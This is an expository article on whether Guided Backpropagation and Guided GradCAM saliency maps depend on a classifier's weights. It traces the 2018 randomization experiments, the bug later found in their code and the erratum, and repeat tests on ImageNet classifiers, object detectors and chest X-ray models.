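# Guided Backpropagation and weight randomization: do its maps reflect the model or the input image?

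## How Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produce their maps

Guided Backpropagation explains the output of an image classifier, a neural network that picks a label for a picture from a fixed list. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the method in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It produces a saliency map, an array of scores in the shape of the image, where each score stands for how much one pixel matters to the network's output. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues multiplied this map by a coarse heatmap for a chosen label and named the product Guided GradCAM. Both methods produce crisp maps in which a viewer can make out details such as stripes and pointed ears.

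Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM are also the subject of a long dispute. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that the maps stayed the same when random numbers replaced the network's trained weights. A software error accounts for part of that result. Even with the error corrected, it is unclear how much the maps reflect the network and how much they reflect the input image.

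### The classifier and the purpose of a map

The classifiers are convolutional networks, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes their usual design. The first layer slides a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights, over the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the image value under it and adds up the products. A filter whose weights go from low to high therefore gives a large value where the image goes from dark to light. The values from one filter, laid out by position, form a feature map. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then sets every negative value to zero and keeps the positive ones. Many networks follow this with max pooling, which shrinks the feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighborhood.

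The next layer takes these feature maps as its input and repeats the process. Dense layers follow after several rounds of this, and each of their units computes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below. The last dense layer gives one number per class, the class score, and a final function (softmax) converts the scores into probabilities. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first layer applies 96 filters to a 224-by-224 image, the fifth layer outputs 9,216 numbers, and the last dense layer gives scores for 1,000 classes. Training sets the weights in all these layers.

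Lower layers are those nearest the image, and upper layers are those nearest the output. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer of their network responded to corners and to edges between colors, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. The dense layers above these distinguish one class from another.

People make saliency maps to find out what a network relies on. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from an image search engine to tell doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced set of pictures. Their heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on the balanced set rose to 90%. A map can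 help fix a problem like this only if it depends on what the network has learned, and Adebayo and colleagues give this reason for testing maps with random weights.

The plainest map of this kind comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score $S_c$. If the score were a linear function of the image, $S_c(I) = w^\top I + b$, the size of each pixel's weight would settle the ranking. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

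$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Backpropagation, which is also used to train these networks, computes all of these derivatives in a single pass from the output back to the image. For a color picture, Simonyan and colleagues made the gradient map by taking the largest absolute derivative across the color channels at each pixel. A high value means only that a small change to that pixel would change the class score a lot. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, call such maps very noisy.

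### The rule at the ReLU

Guided Backpropagation changes one step of this backward pass. Take a single ReLU. Let $y$ be the number that entered it on the way up, and $R$ the number that arrives from above on the way down. In an ordinary gradient computation $R$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to the ReLU's output. Let $T$ be what the ReLU hands on to the layer below, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Then

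$$T = \begin{cases} \mathbf{1}[y>0]\,R & \text{gradient map}\\ \mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R & \text{DeconvNet}\\ \mathbf{1}[y>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R & \text{Guided Backpropagation.}\end{cases}$$

DeconvNet is the older method of Zeiler and Fergus. The factor $\mathbf{1}[y>0]$ is the derivative of the ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs because small changes to the input leave the output at zero. The factor $\mathbf{1}[R>0]$, which Nie and colleagues call the backward ReLU, is not part of the derivative. It sets negative values to zero during the backward pass. The three methods differ only at the ReLU. Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet handles convolution and max pooling just as the gradient does.

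Four units are enough to show the difference.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $y$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Value from above $R$ | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Gradient map | −0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| DeconvNet | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Units 1 and 4 were active in the forward pass, and their negative values from the layer above mean that a stronger response from them would lower the class score. The gradient keeps this evidence against the class, while DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation discard it. Unit 2 was inactive in the forward pass, but DeconvNet still passes its value of 0.7 because the DeconvNet rule doesn't use the forward input. Guided Backpropagation passes only the value for unit 3, which was active and received a positive value from above.

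The deletions happen at every ReLU on the way down, and they add up to something that is no longer a derivative of anything. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units with weight 1 each, and the class score is 0.9 times the first unit minus 0.9 times the second. Brightening the pixel leaves the score where it was, and the true derivative is 0. Guided Backpropagation deletes the −0.9 and gives the pixel a score of 0.9. Springenberg and colleagues were open about this and described their quantity as an "imputed" version of the gradient. There is a further oddity. In the matrix notation of Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, one layer of the backward pass reads

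$$r_l = W_l^\top \left[M_l\, r_{l+1}\right]^+,$$

where $r_{l+1}$ holds the values from above, $M_l$ zeroes the inactive units, $[\cdot]^+$ zeroes the negative entries and $W_l^\top$ runs the layer's weights backwards. Because of the $[\cdot]^+$ the pass is not linear. One consequence is that the map for "cat score minus dog score" generally differs from the cat map minus the dog map, whereas for true gradients the two are equal.

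*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant of Guided Backpropagation to explain a network that detects which way up a photo is. According to the paper, a pixel stands out only if every unit is active and every derivative is positive along at least one path from it to the output. Far more pixels therefore end at zero than in the gradient map, which is why the maps look so clean. But this condition applies to single paths, and a network's score depends on all of them together, including those that lower it.

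### Why the sharp maps caught on

Zeiler and Fergus built DeconvNet to find which image pattern had activated a given unit. It runs a trained network in reverse by undoing the pooling, applying a ReLU, and then convolving with flipped copies of the original filters. They argued that because feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, their reconstructions should not be negative either. Undoing the pooling requires "switches", which record where each maximum was, and these carry information about the particular image down to the pixels.

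Springenberg and colleagues in Freiburg had removed the pooling layers from their network, so it had no switches. Without switches, DeconvNet gave no sharp, recognizable structure for the higher layers. They therefore combined DeconvNet's rule with the gradient's, so that the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs replaced the switches. They reasoned that negative values correspond to units that work against the one they wanted to visualize. To compare the methods, they added max pooling to the network after training. Because this could have handicapped DeconvNet, they also tested a network that had max pooling from the start. Guided Backpropagation gave cleaner pictures in both comparisons, which they judged by how the pictures looked.

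The method did very well by that standard of the time. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, judged its maps the sharpest in their comparison and included the method in a free software library. They also ran it on four well-known classifiers with error rates from 41.8% down to 23.4%, and noticed on two example images that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused maps. The four networks differ in architecture as well as in weights, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of what a network learned from the effect of its architecture. The method also required only one forward and one backward pass, with no retraining.

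### GradCAM and the product

One defect was plain early on. Selvaraju and colleagues showed a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the Guided Backpropagation map for "cat" and the map for "dog" were nearly identical. Their answer, GradCAM, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where feature maps still have a spatial layout but already respond to things like object parts. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map there and $Z$ for its number of positions. GradCAM averages the true gradient of the class score over each feature map to get a weight, then adds up the feature maps with those weights:

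$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The ReLU at the end keeps only regions that count in favor of the class. For the common VGG-16 network the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which singles out the cat well enough but cannot show stripes or whiskers. To get the detail back, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map $G^c$:

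$$\text{Guided GradCAM} = \mathrm{upsample}(L^c)\odot G^c.$$

In Guided GradCAM, the GradCAM heatmap determines roughly where the map is bright, and all detail finer than one heatmap cell comes from Guided Backpropagation. Any doubt about Guided Backpropagation therefore also applies to this fine detail, which is what makes Guided GradCAM attractive.

Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers visualizations of photographs that each contained two objects. The workers named the right object 61.23% of the time with Guided GradCAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. They also did better with DeconvNet, at 53.33%, than with Guided Backpropagation, even though Guided Backpropagation was "more aesthetically pleasing."

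### Randomizing a network and comparing the maps

The dispute centers on a test that compares a trained network's map for an image with the map it produces after some of its weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in two ways. Cascading randomization starts at the output and works down, randomizing one layer after another until no learned weights remain. Independent randomization re-initializes a single layer and leaves the others trained, which helps to isolate that layer's contribution. The early steps of the cascade change only the upper layers, so everything the network computes below them on the forward pass, including which ReLUs are active, stays the same.

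Comparing maps by eye does not scale, so researchers use similarity measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch, and identical images score 1. Rank correlation ignores layout and sorts each map's pixels by score, then measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse. Some researchers drop the signs of the scores first, so that strong evidence for a class ranks the same as equally strong evidence against it. HOG compares the directions of local edges in the two maps. As a baseline, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps for 50 images against random noise, and all these measures were within 0.002 of zero.

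Similarity measures have no natural threshold above which two maps count as the same. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) borrows one from earlier work on how similar people judge images to be at a given SSIM, and defines a method's sensitivity to a layer as one minus the SSIM. The measures can also disagree about whether a map changed. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps scored about 0.99 on HOG and 1.00 on rank correlation after the final layers of VGG-16 were randomized, but only 0.45 to 0.56 on SSIM.

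### Three separate questions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, traces many of their failures to people using a method to answer questions it wasn't designed for. Researchers often conflate three questions about Guided Backpropagation: whether the map changes when the weights change, whether it looks like the input, and whether it shows what the model used.

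Weight randomization tests whether a map depends on the model's weights. A map can change under randomization without explaining any prediction. For example, a map that only displayed the first layer's weights as gray dots would change completely. A map that stays the same is stronger evidence against the method. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully, because the prediction depends on that layer. The result can also differ from layer to layer, so a claim that a map is insensitive to the weights should specify which weights.

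Likeness to the input is a relation between the map and the photograph. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, measure it as the cosine of the angle between the map $R$ and the image $x$, both read as long lists of numbers:

$$\alpha(R,x) = \frac{\langle R, x\rangle}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}.$$

A perfect copy of the input scores 1 at any brightness, but a high score does not show that the map is independent of the model. For example, a map could be the input photograph with everything the network disregards blacked out. Everything still visible would come from the input, yet a different network would produce a different map.

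Finding out what the model used requires changing the image and measuring the effect on the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the resulting drops in score with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.254 for GradCAM and 0.261 for Guided GradCAM. All three are low, and multiplying the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map raised the correlation by only 0.007. Two groups that agree that Guided Backpropagation maps resemble the input disagree about whether they reflect the network's decisions. Nie and colleagues conclude that the method partially recovers the image and is in principle unrelated to those decisions. Zheng and colleagues hold that it recovers the part of the image that the network uses to decide.

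## The 2018 randomization experiments and their correction

For a linear function of two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of deep networks to test whether their saliency maps also change. They ran a companion test with shuffled training labels.

### Networks, methods and measures

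The main experiments used Inception v3, a deep convolutional classifier, with published weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. With these weights, the network's top five predictions include the correct label for 93.9% of test images. Inception v3 consists mostly of blocks that apply filters of several sizes side by side, so the team randomized it block by block, in 17 steps from the output down to the image. At each step, they replaced all the trainable parameters in a block with draws from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off. Draws from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

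The 2018 paper repeated the tests on two small networks that classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). One was a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 1,024 units, which reached 99.2% accuracy on the digits. The other had only dense layers and reached 98.7%.

The comparison included Guided Backpropagation, GradCAM, Guided GradCAM, the plain gradient and three variants of the gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

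The team scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 before comparing it with its counterpart, so a map that only became fainter would count as unchanged. They computed rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores. For the ImageNet photographs, they also used SSIM, in windows of 5 pixels, and HOG, in cells of 16 by 16 pixels. They left out these two measures for the images of digits and clothing, which are mostly black and have an artificial structure.

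When compared with random noise, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, like the plain gradient, scored within 0.005 of zero on every measure. Two maps of pure noise could score slightly higher, up to 0.078 on HOG. These comparisons establish the bottom of the scale, but there was no similar reference for the top. For example, nobody measured how similar the maps of two separately trained, equally accurate networks would be, which would have shown how much change to expect between two good models.

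### The results as first published

Gradient maps changed when the team randomized the weights. GradCAM maps changed too, though less. GradCAM's SSIM scores stayed near the top of the scale, as did those of the two guided methods, so SSIM alone would not have distinguished GradCAM from them.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on the similarity measure. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline remained visible after the team had randomized several blocks. Rank correlation without signs, SSIM and HOG all reflected this similarity, but rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survived because both methods multiply by the input image, but the maps no longer showed which pixels had counted for or against the label in the original network.

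For Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, by contrast, the team reported no change in either map on any network or measure, no matter how many layers the cascade had randomized. In the independent randomization tests, both maps also stayed almost the same whichever single layer the team re-initialized.

The team also tested an Inception v4 network, a larger relative of Inception v3, that predicted children's ages from skeletal X-rays. The data came from a contest run by the Radiological Society of North America. They made one Guided Backpropagation map with the trained network and another after replacing all of its weights with random numbers. They compared the maps by eye, for a single X-ray, and found them virtually indistinguishable. If that were right, a doctor looking at a crisp map of a child's bones could not tell whether the network had learned anything about bones.

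"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared methods whose maps changed little after weight randomization to an edge detector, an image filter that outlines sharp transitions without using a model. The comparison fits a map that ignores every weight in the network, and it is much of the reason the paper is well known.

### An error in the code

Three referees reviewed Adebayo and colleagues' submission to the December 2018 NeurIPS conference, and one of them found signs of errors before publication. This referee objected that the description of Guided Backpropagation set activations to zero where it should have set gradients to zero, and asked, "Was the implementation correct?" The referee also noticed that the Guided GradCAM maps looked pixel for pixel the same as the Guided Backpropagation maps next to them. Guided GradCAM is the product of the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, so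 it must be zero wherever either of them is zero. In one figure, however, GradCAM gave the top left corner a weight of zero, but the Guided GradCAM map was not zero there. The referee still recommended acceptance, with a score of 7, but because of such flaws would not have argued strongly against rejection.

The published results also showed the Guided GradCAM map staying fixed under randomization while the GradCAM heatmap changed. This is puzzling because Guided GradCAM is the product of the GradCAM heatmap and the Guided Backpropagation map. If only the heatmap changes, the product must change at those pixels wherever the Guided Backpropagation map is not zero. For example, if a pixel has a Guided Backpropagation score of 0.5 and randomization lowers its heatmap value from 0.8 to 0.1, its Guided GradCAM score falls from 0.40 to 0.05. The discrepancy suggests a mistake in the computation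 or the display, but it is unknown whether this was the mistake that came to light later.

The error in the 2018 experiments came to light through the review of a different paper. Sixt and colleagues thank an anonymous referee of their earlier work for encouraging them to report randomization tests, and call this the starting point of *When Explanations Lie*. They randomized a VGG-16 network from the last layer to the first, and their Guided Backpropagation maps did not match the published ones. In a footnote, they write that they "were able to confirm a bug" in the 2018 implementation. The bug had kept the maps of both Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM identical for the early layers. The footnote does not describe the bug further. Their maps came from a separate software package, so the two groups are unlikely to have shared a coding error.

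Guided Backpropagation's formula already makes complete invariance implausible. The last step of the backward pass, in the notation of Sixt and colleagues, is

$$r_1 = W_1^\top a, \qquad a = \left[M_1\, r_2\right]^+ .$$

The list $a$ holds one nonnegative number per first-layer unit. $W_1^\top$ multiplies each unit's filter by its number, and the map is the sum of these scaled filters. For example, a unit might take three pixels with values 1, 2 and 4 as input, have the trained filter (−1, 0, 1), and receive 0.9 from the layer above. The filter's output is −1 + 4 = 3, so the unit is active and the map over these pixels is (−0.9, 0, 0.9). If the filter is replaced with the random numbers (0.3, −0.8, 0.5), the output is 0.3 − 1.6 + 2 = 0.7 and the unit is still active. If it still receives 0.9 from above, the map becomes (0.27, −0.72, 0.45), and its darkest pixel moves from the left to the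 middle.

In a real network, randomizing the first layer's filters changes which of its units are active. This changes the input to every layer above, and therefore which units are active there too. Randomizing the top layer does not change which units are active in the layers below it.

Adebayo and colleagues published a correction, headed "Guided Backprop Errata," in their paper's code repository. They write that an earlier version of the paper described Guided Backpropagation as completely invariant to re-initialization, and that "this is not the case." The method is invariant only to the weights of the higher layers, and its map became distorted when they randomized the lower layers of Inception v3. They add that the map from a completely random network still looks very much like the input image, and that "the findings in the paper remain unchanged." They also updated the preprint and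 supplied code for repeating the corrected experiment.

### A network with some layers trained and some random

Evidence that the lower layers matter was available before the NeurIPS paper appeared. Nie and colleagues had presented their theory of Guided Backpropagation at another conference earlier in 2018, and one of their experiments used VGG-16 networks with trained weights in some layers and random weights in others. The NeurIPS paper cites this work and calls its own findings similar.

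Nie and colleagues ran the experiment in two ways. In one, they loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left all later layers random, which produces the same networks as the stages of a cascade. In the other, they loaded all the trained weights except those of a single layer, as in independent randomization. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. They made the maps for a photograph of a tabby cat, using the class with the highest score.

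| Layers with trained weights | Layers with random weights | Guided Backpropagation map |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | Keeps some patches of the photograph and drops the rest |
| Up to the 11th of 13 convolutions | Last two convolutions and all dense layers | Almost the same as with all layers trained |
| All except the 11th convolution | 11th convolution | Clean, without background |
| All except the 5th convolution | 5th convolution | Clean, with much of the background |
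| All except the 1st convolution | 1st convolution | Blurry |
| None | All | Shows every fine detail of the photograph |

A layer's effect on the map depends little on how many weights it has. The dense layers of VGG-16 hold about 124 million of the network's 138 million weights, yet randomizing them all, along with two convolutional layers, hardly changed the map. Randomizing the first convolutional layer's 1,728 filter weights was enough to blur it.

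The convolutional layers also contribute in different ways. As Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into more of them, from the bottom up, more patches of the photograph disappeared from the map. One effect of training is therefore to remove background from the map. The blur is harder to explain. A network with entirely random weights reproduces the photograph in fine detail, so random filters in the first layer do not cause blur by themselves. The blur appears when those filters sit below layers that were trained to work with different filters.

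Nie and colleagues judged these maps by eye, mostly on one photograph, and reported no similarity scores for them. This is weak evidence for how much each layer matters in general, but one clear exception is enough to refute the claim that the map stays the same whichever layer is randomized. The erratum later reported distortion in Inception v3, a network with a quite different design.

### Which findings stand

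The finding about the upper layers holds. Using their own software, Sixt and colleagues found that the Guided Backpropagation map for VGG-16 stays identical when the last dense layer is randomized. Nie and colleagues had earlier found nearly the same result when all the dense layers were randomized at once. If a bug reset the last layer, the network's predictions would be no better than chance, but the Guided Backpropagation map would look the same.

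As far as anyone has reported, the results for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are also still valid, because the bug that Sixt and colleagues confirmed affected only the two guided methods.

The claim that the maps are completely invariant is wrong, and so is the claim from the independent test that randomizing any single layer makes no difference. The X-ray example is also in doubt. It compared a trained network with one in which every layer was random, including the lower ones, and randomizing every layer distorts the map for Inception v3 when the corrected code is used. In the erratum, Adebayo and colleagues discuss neither the X-ray network nor the small networks for digits and clothing, so there are no corrected results for these.

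The erratum concerns Guided Backpropagation alone. Guided Backpropagation's invariance to the upper layers does not carry over to Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM heatmap. GradCAM computes its weights from the gradient of the class score, which passes through the upper layers, and its heatmap did change in the 2018 tests. A correct Guided GradCAM map should therefore become brighter in some regions and darker in others when the upper layers are random, while the fine detail within each region stays the same. A similarity measure that responds mostly to fine detail could miss this change.

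Adebayo and colleagues also changed the comparison when they defended their overall findings. The original test compared a trained network's map with a randomized network's map. In the erratum, they concede that these maps differ when the lower layers are random, but point out that the random network's map resembles the input. Both were true in the VGG-16 experiment, where the random network's map showed the whole photograph and the trained network's map showed parts of it. Each map looked like the photograph, but a viewer who saw both could have told them apart.

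Someone who sees only one map has nothing to compare it with, and the random network's map looks plausible on its own, with clear contours in the right places. The 2018 paper's main advice was not to trust a saliency map just because it looks convincing. The corrected experiment supports that advice about as well as the faulty one did, but it does not support the stronger claim that Guided Backpropagation maps are independent of the model.

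How much this matters to users depends on what else they can see. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw dog photographs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale. Some of the models were defective, including one with re-initialized weights. People recognized bad models mainly from their wrong predictions and made little use of the maps. The study used maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, so it does not show whether a crisp Guided Backpropagation map would have misled anyone. It does suggest that people who can see the predictions of a network with a random top layer would be unlikely to mistake it for a good one.

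### The old claim after the correction

Specialists soon adopted the narrower wording. In the same 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues say that methods that change the backward pass and add up positive values are invariant to a network's "higher layer parameters", and note that this agrees with Sixt and colleagues. They conclude that such methods are ineffective for finding faults in a model's weights. This follows for damage to the upper layers, but it goes further than the evidence for damage that reaches the lower layers, where the erratum reports a visible distortion.

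Sixt and colleagues likewise credit the 2018 paper with showing that Guided Backpropagation ignores the parameters of later layers. The paper originally claimed more, but only this finding remains after the correction. A reader who knows the paper only through such a citation might never learn that it was corrected.

The page that carries the erratum also still opens with the broad claim. Its summary of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues describes some saliency methods as "independent both of the model and of the data generating process." The correction, that Guided Backpropagation, the best-known example, does depend on part of the model, appears only after the descriptions of the experiments.

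## Repeats of the test on other networks, object detectors and medical images

The erratum covers only Inception v3, and Nie and colleagues judged their VGG-16 maps by eye. Four other groups have made Guided Backpropagation maps with random weights, using more images and a wider range of networks. They disagree about how much the maps change, partly because they measured the change differently.

### VGG-16 and ResNet-50

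Sixt and colleagues ran the cascade on two ImageNet classifiers. VGG-16 is a plain stack of 13 convolutional and three dense layers. ResNet-50 is much deeper and has a single dense layer and skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. For 200 validation images, they scaled the maps from the original and randomized networks to the range from 0 to 1 and computed the SSIM between them. To check that 200 images were enough, they resampled the images (a bootstrap) and plotted 99% confidence intervals around the averages.

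The tests covered Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and several other methods that change the rules of the backward pass. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), for example, passes the class score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. DeepLIFT uses the difference between the network's response to the image and its response to a reference, such as a blurred copy.

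For some methods, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the cascade had randomized some convolutional layers, while for others the maps changed. The methods divided the same way on ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, so the insensitivity is not peculiar to VGG-16's large dense layers. Sixt and colleagues conclude that all the methods with a modified backward pass except DeepLIFT ignore the upper layers, and they include Guided Backpropagation among those that fail.

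The Guided Backpropagation map for VGG-16 does not change when the last dense layer is randomized, but it has changed by the time the cascading randomization reaches the early convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues show the decline as a curve and do not say at which layer it begins. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, the map barely changed when all the dense layers and the top two convolutional layers were random, so the visible change on VGG-16 starts somewhere below those two convolutional layers.

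Sixt and colleagues also tested a mixed form of LRP that uses a gradient-like rule in the dense layers and a modified rule in the convolutional ones. Randomizing VGG-16's weights mostly changed the local brightness of the method's maps and left the underlying image structure in place. Guided GradCAM is built similarly, so this result supports the expectation that its maps would also keep their fine detail and only brighten or dim by region.

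### Random, standard and robust ResNets

Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) ran the test in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* because they wanted to use Guided Backpropagation to compare standard networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make it err. If Guided Backpropagation's maps did not depend on the weights, as Adebayo and colleagues had reported, the comparison would have been worthless.

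They made maps with randomly initialized, standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and the maps looked very different from one another. They concluded that Guided Backpropagation does depend on the weights, and they released their code. They could not compare it with the code for the 2018 paper, because that paper's repository contained no implementation when they looked.

Itazuri and colleagues compared the maps by eye and computed no similarity scores. They also compared whole networks, so they cannot tell which layers caused the differences, and the lower layers may account for all of them. The first-layer filters had smaller values in the robust networks than in the standard ones, which Itazuri and colleagues link to a weaker response to faint edges and textures. Their result contradicts the claim of complete invariance but is compatible with a map that does not depend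 on the upper layers.

Their comparison of the two trained networks goes further than a randomization test can. The standard ResNet-50's maps showed fine textures, such as an insect's wing and a dog's hair, and the robust network's maps left them out. Itazuri and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the networks' accuracy, without using any maps:

| ResNet-50 | Standard training | Adversarial training |
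|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary ImageNet images | 75.84% | 71.52% |
| Attacks withstood (weaker of two strengths) | 0.78% | 81.25% |
| Correct when the images are repainted with foreign textures | 6.90% | 11.08% |

The robust network did worse on ordinary photographs but better on images whose textures had been replaced but whose outlines remained. It also overtook the standard network as the team applied more rounds of a median filter, which removes noise and weak edges but keeps strong edges. The difference between the maps thus matched a difference in what the networks used. Itazuri and colleagues recommend comparing such maps with a baseline from another network, because a single map can mislead.

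### Object detectors

An object detector labels each object it finds in a picture and draws a bounding box around it. A saliency map can explain the label or any one coordinate of the box. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested three detectors trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They used Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both. They randomized a growing share of the weights, starting from the last layers, until no trained weights remained.

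They measured SSIM on 15 images and also scored the maps by eye. For the scoring, they compared the fully random detector's map with the trained one's on six criteria, each worth one point. A method gained a point if the random detector's map had a different texture, had a different range of values, or highlighted more than one object. It lost a point if that map looked like the output of an edge detector, highlighted only the object in question, or contained artifacts such as a checkerboard. The opposite finding on any criterion had the opposite effect on the score. A method also gained one extra point for passing at least one criterion, so the highest possible score was 7.

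| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided Backpropagation deletes negative values at ReLUs, but the EfficientDet-D0 detector has no ReLUs. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that the method therefore behaves like the plain gradient on this detector, so its perfect score there does not count in favor of Guided Backpropagation.

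The only fault found on SSD was that the maps resembled the output of an edge detector. As more of the weights were randomized, the smoothed Guided Backpropagation map sharply outlined features of the scene, including some outside the person whose label it was meant to explain. All four methods had this fault on SSD, including Integrated Gradients, which does not change the gradient rule, so the backward ReLU cannot be the only cause of the outlines.

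Faster R-CNN is the only detector on which Guided Backpropagation scored worse than Integrated Gradients. Its maps kept the same texture, did not spread to other objects and contained a checkerboard pattern. The checkerboard also distorted the similarity scores. It moved across the image as the weights changed, but SSIM stayed fairly high because the shifted patterns resembled each other. A high SSIM here is therefore poor evidence that the random detector's map shows the same things as the trained detector's map.

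The paper is also inconsistent about whether the maps pass the weight test. In their results, Padmanabhan and colleagues state that every method passes, because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the SSIM all changed. But in the conclusion, they describe SSD's maps as insensitive to the weights and Faster R-CNN as a failure. They find that, in general, the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. For Guided Backpropagation, the evidence for this comes from only two detectors and 15 images if EfficientDet-D0 is excluded.

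### Chest X-rays

Medical researchers often use saliency maps to locate disease. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images, some showing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the other has 14,863, some showing pneumonia. The team retrained Inception v3, the network used in the 2018 study, to detect each disease and then ran the cascade on it.

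They also set a threshold for how much a map must change. With $R$ for a trained network's map, $R'$ for the map after every layer is random, and bars for averages, a method passes if

$$\overline{\mathrm{SSIM}}\big(R(x),\,R'(x)\big) \;<\; \overline{\mathrm{SSIM}}\big(R(x_i),\,R(x_j)\big).$$

The left side compares two maps of the same X-ray, while the right side compares the trained network's maps of two different X-rays, averaged over 50 random pairs. Randomizing the network must therefore change the map at least as much as switching to a different X-ray does.

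Guided Backpropagation, GradCAM and Guided GradCAM all passed on both collections. The 2018 test found the opposite for the two guided methods, on the same type of network and with the same order of randomization. The other five methods, including the plain gradient, all failed on the pneumothorax images. This is even more surprising, because elsewhere the plain gradient is the standard example of a method whose map changes when the weights are randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), for instance, reports that all the tested methods that leave the gradient unmodified are sensitive to cascading randomization.

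The threshold probably explains the reversal. It differs between methods and is low for those with noisy maps, because two noisy maps score low on SSIM whatever they depict. SmoothGrad maps of the same pneumothorax image from two trained networks, for example, had an average SSIM of only 0.176. Suppose a noisy method scores 0.20 between patients and 0.25 after randomization. It fails, although its maps have little in common. A method with smooth maps might score 0.70 between patients and 0.60 after randomization, and it passes although its maps are still much alike.

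*Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2023) later applied the same framework to six of the eight methods, using X-rays from a collection of 40,561 images of arms and hands. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and its smoothed version passed the randomization test, and GradCAM failed. All four results are the opposite of those on the pneumothorax images. The study left out Guided Backpropagation, so it doesn't show whether that method would still pass on arm and hand X-rays.

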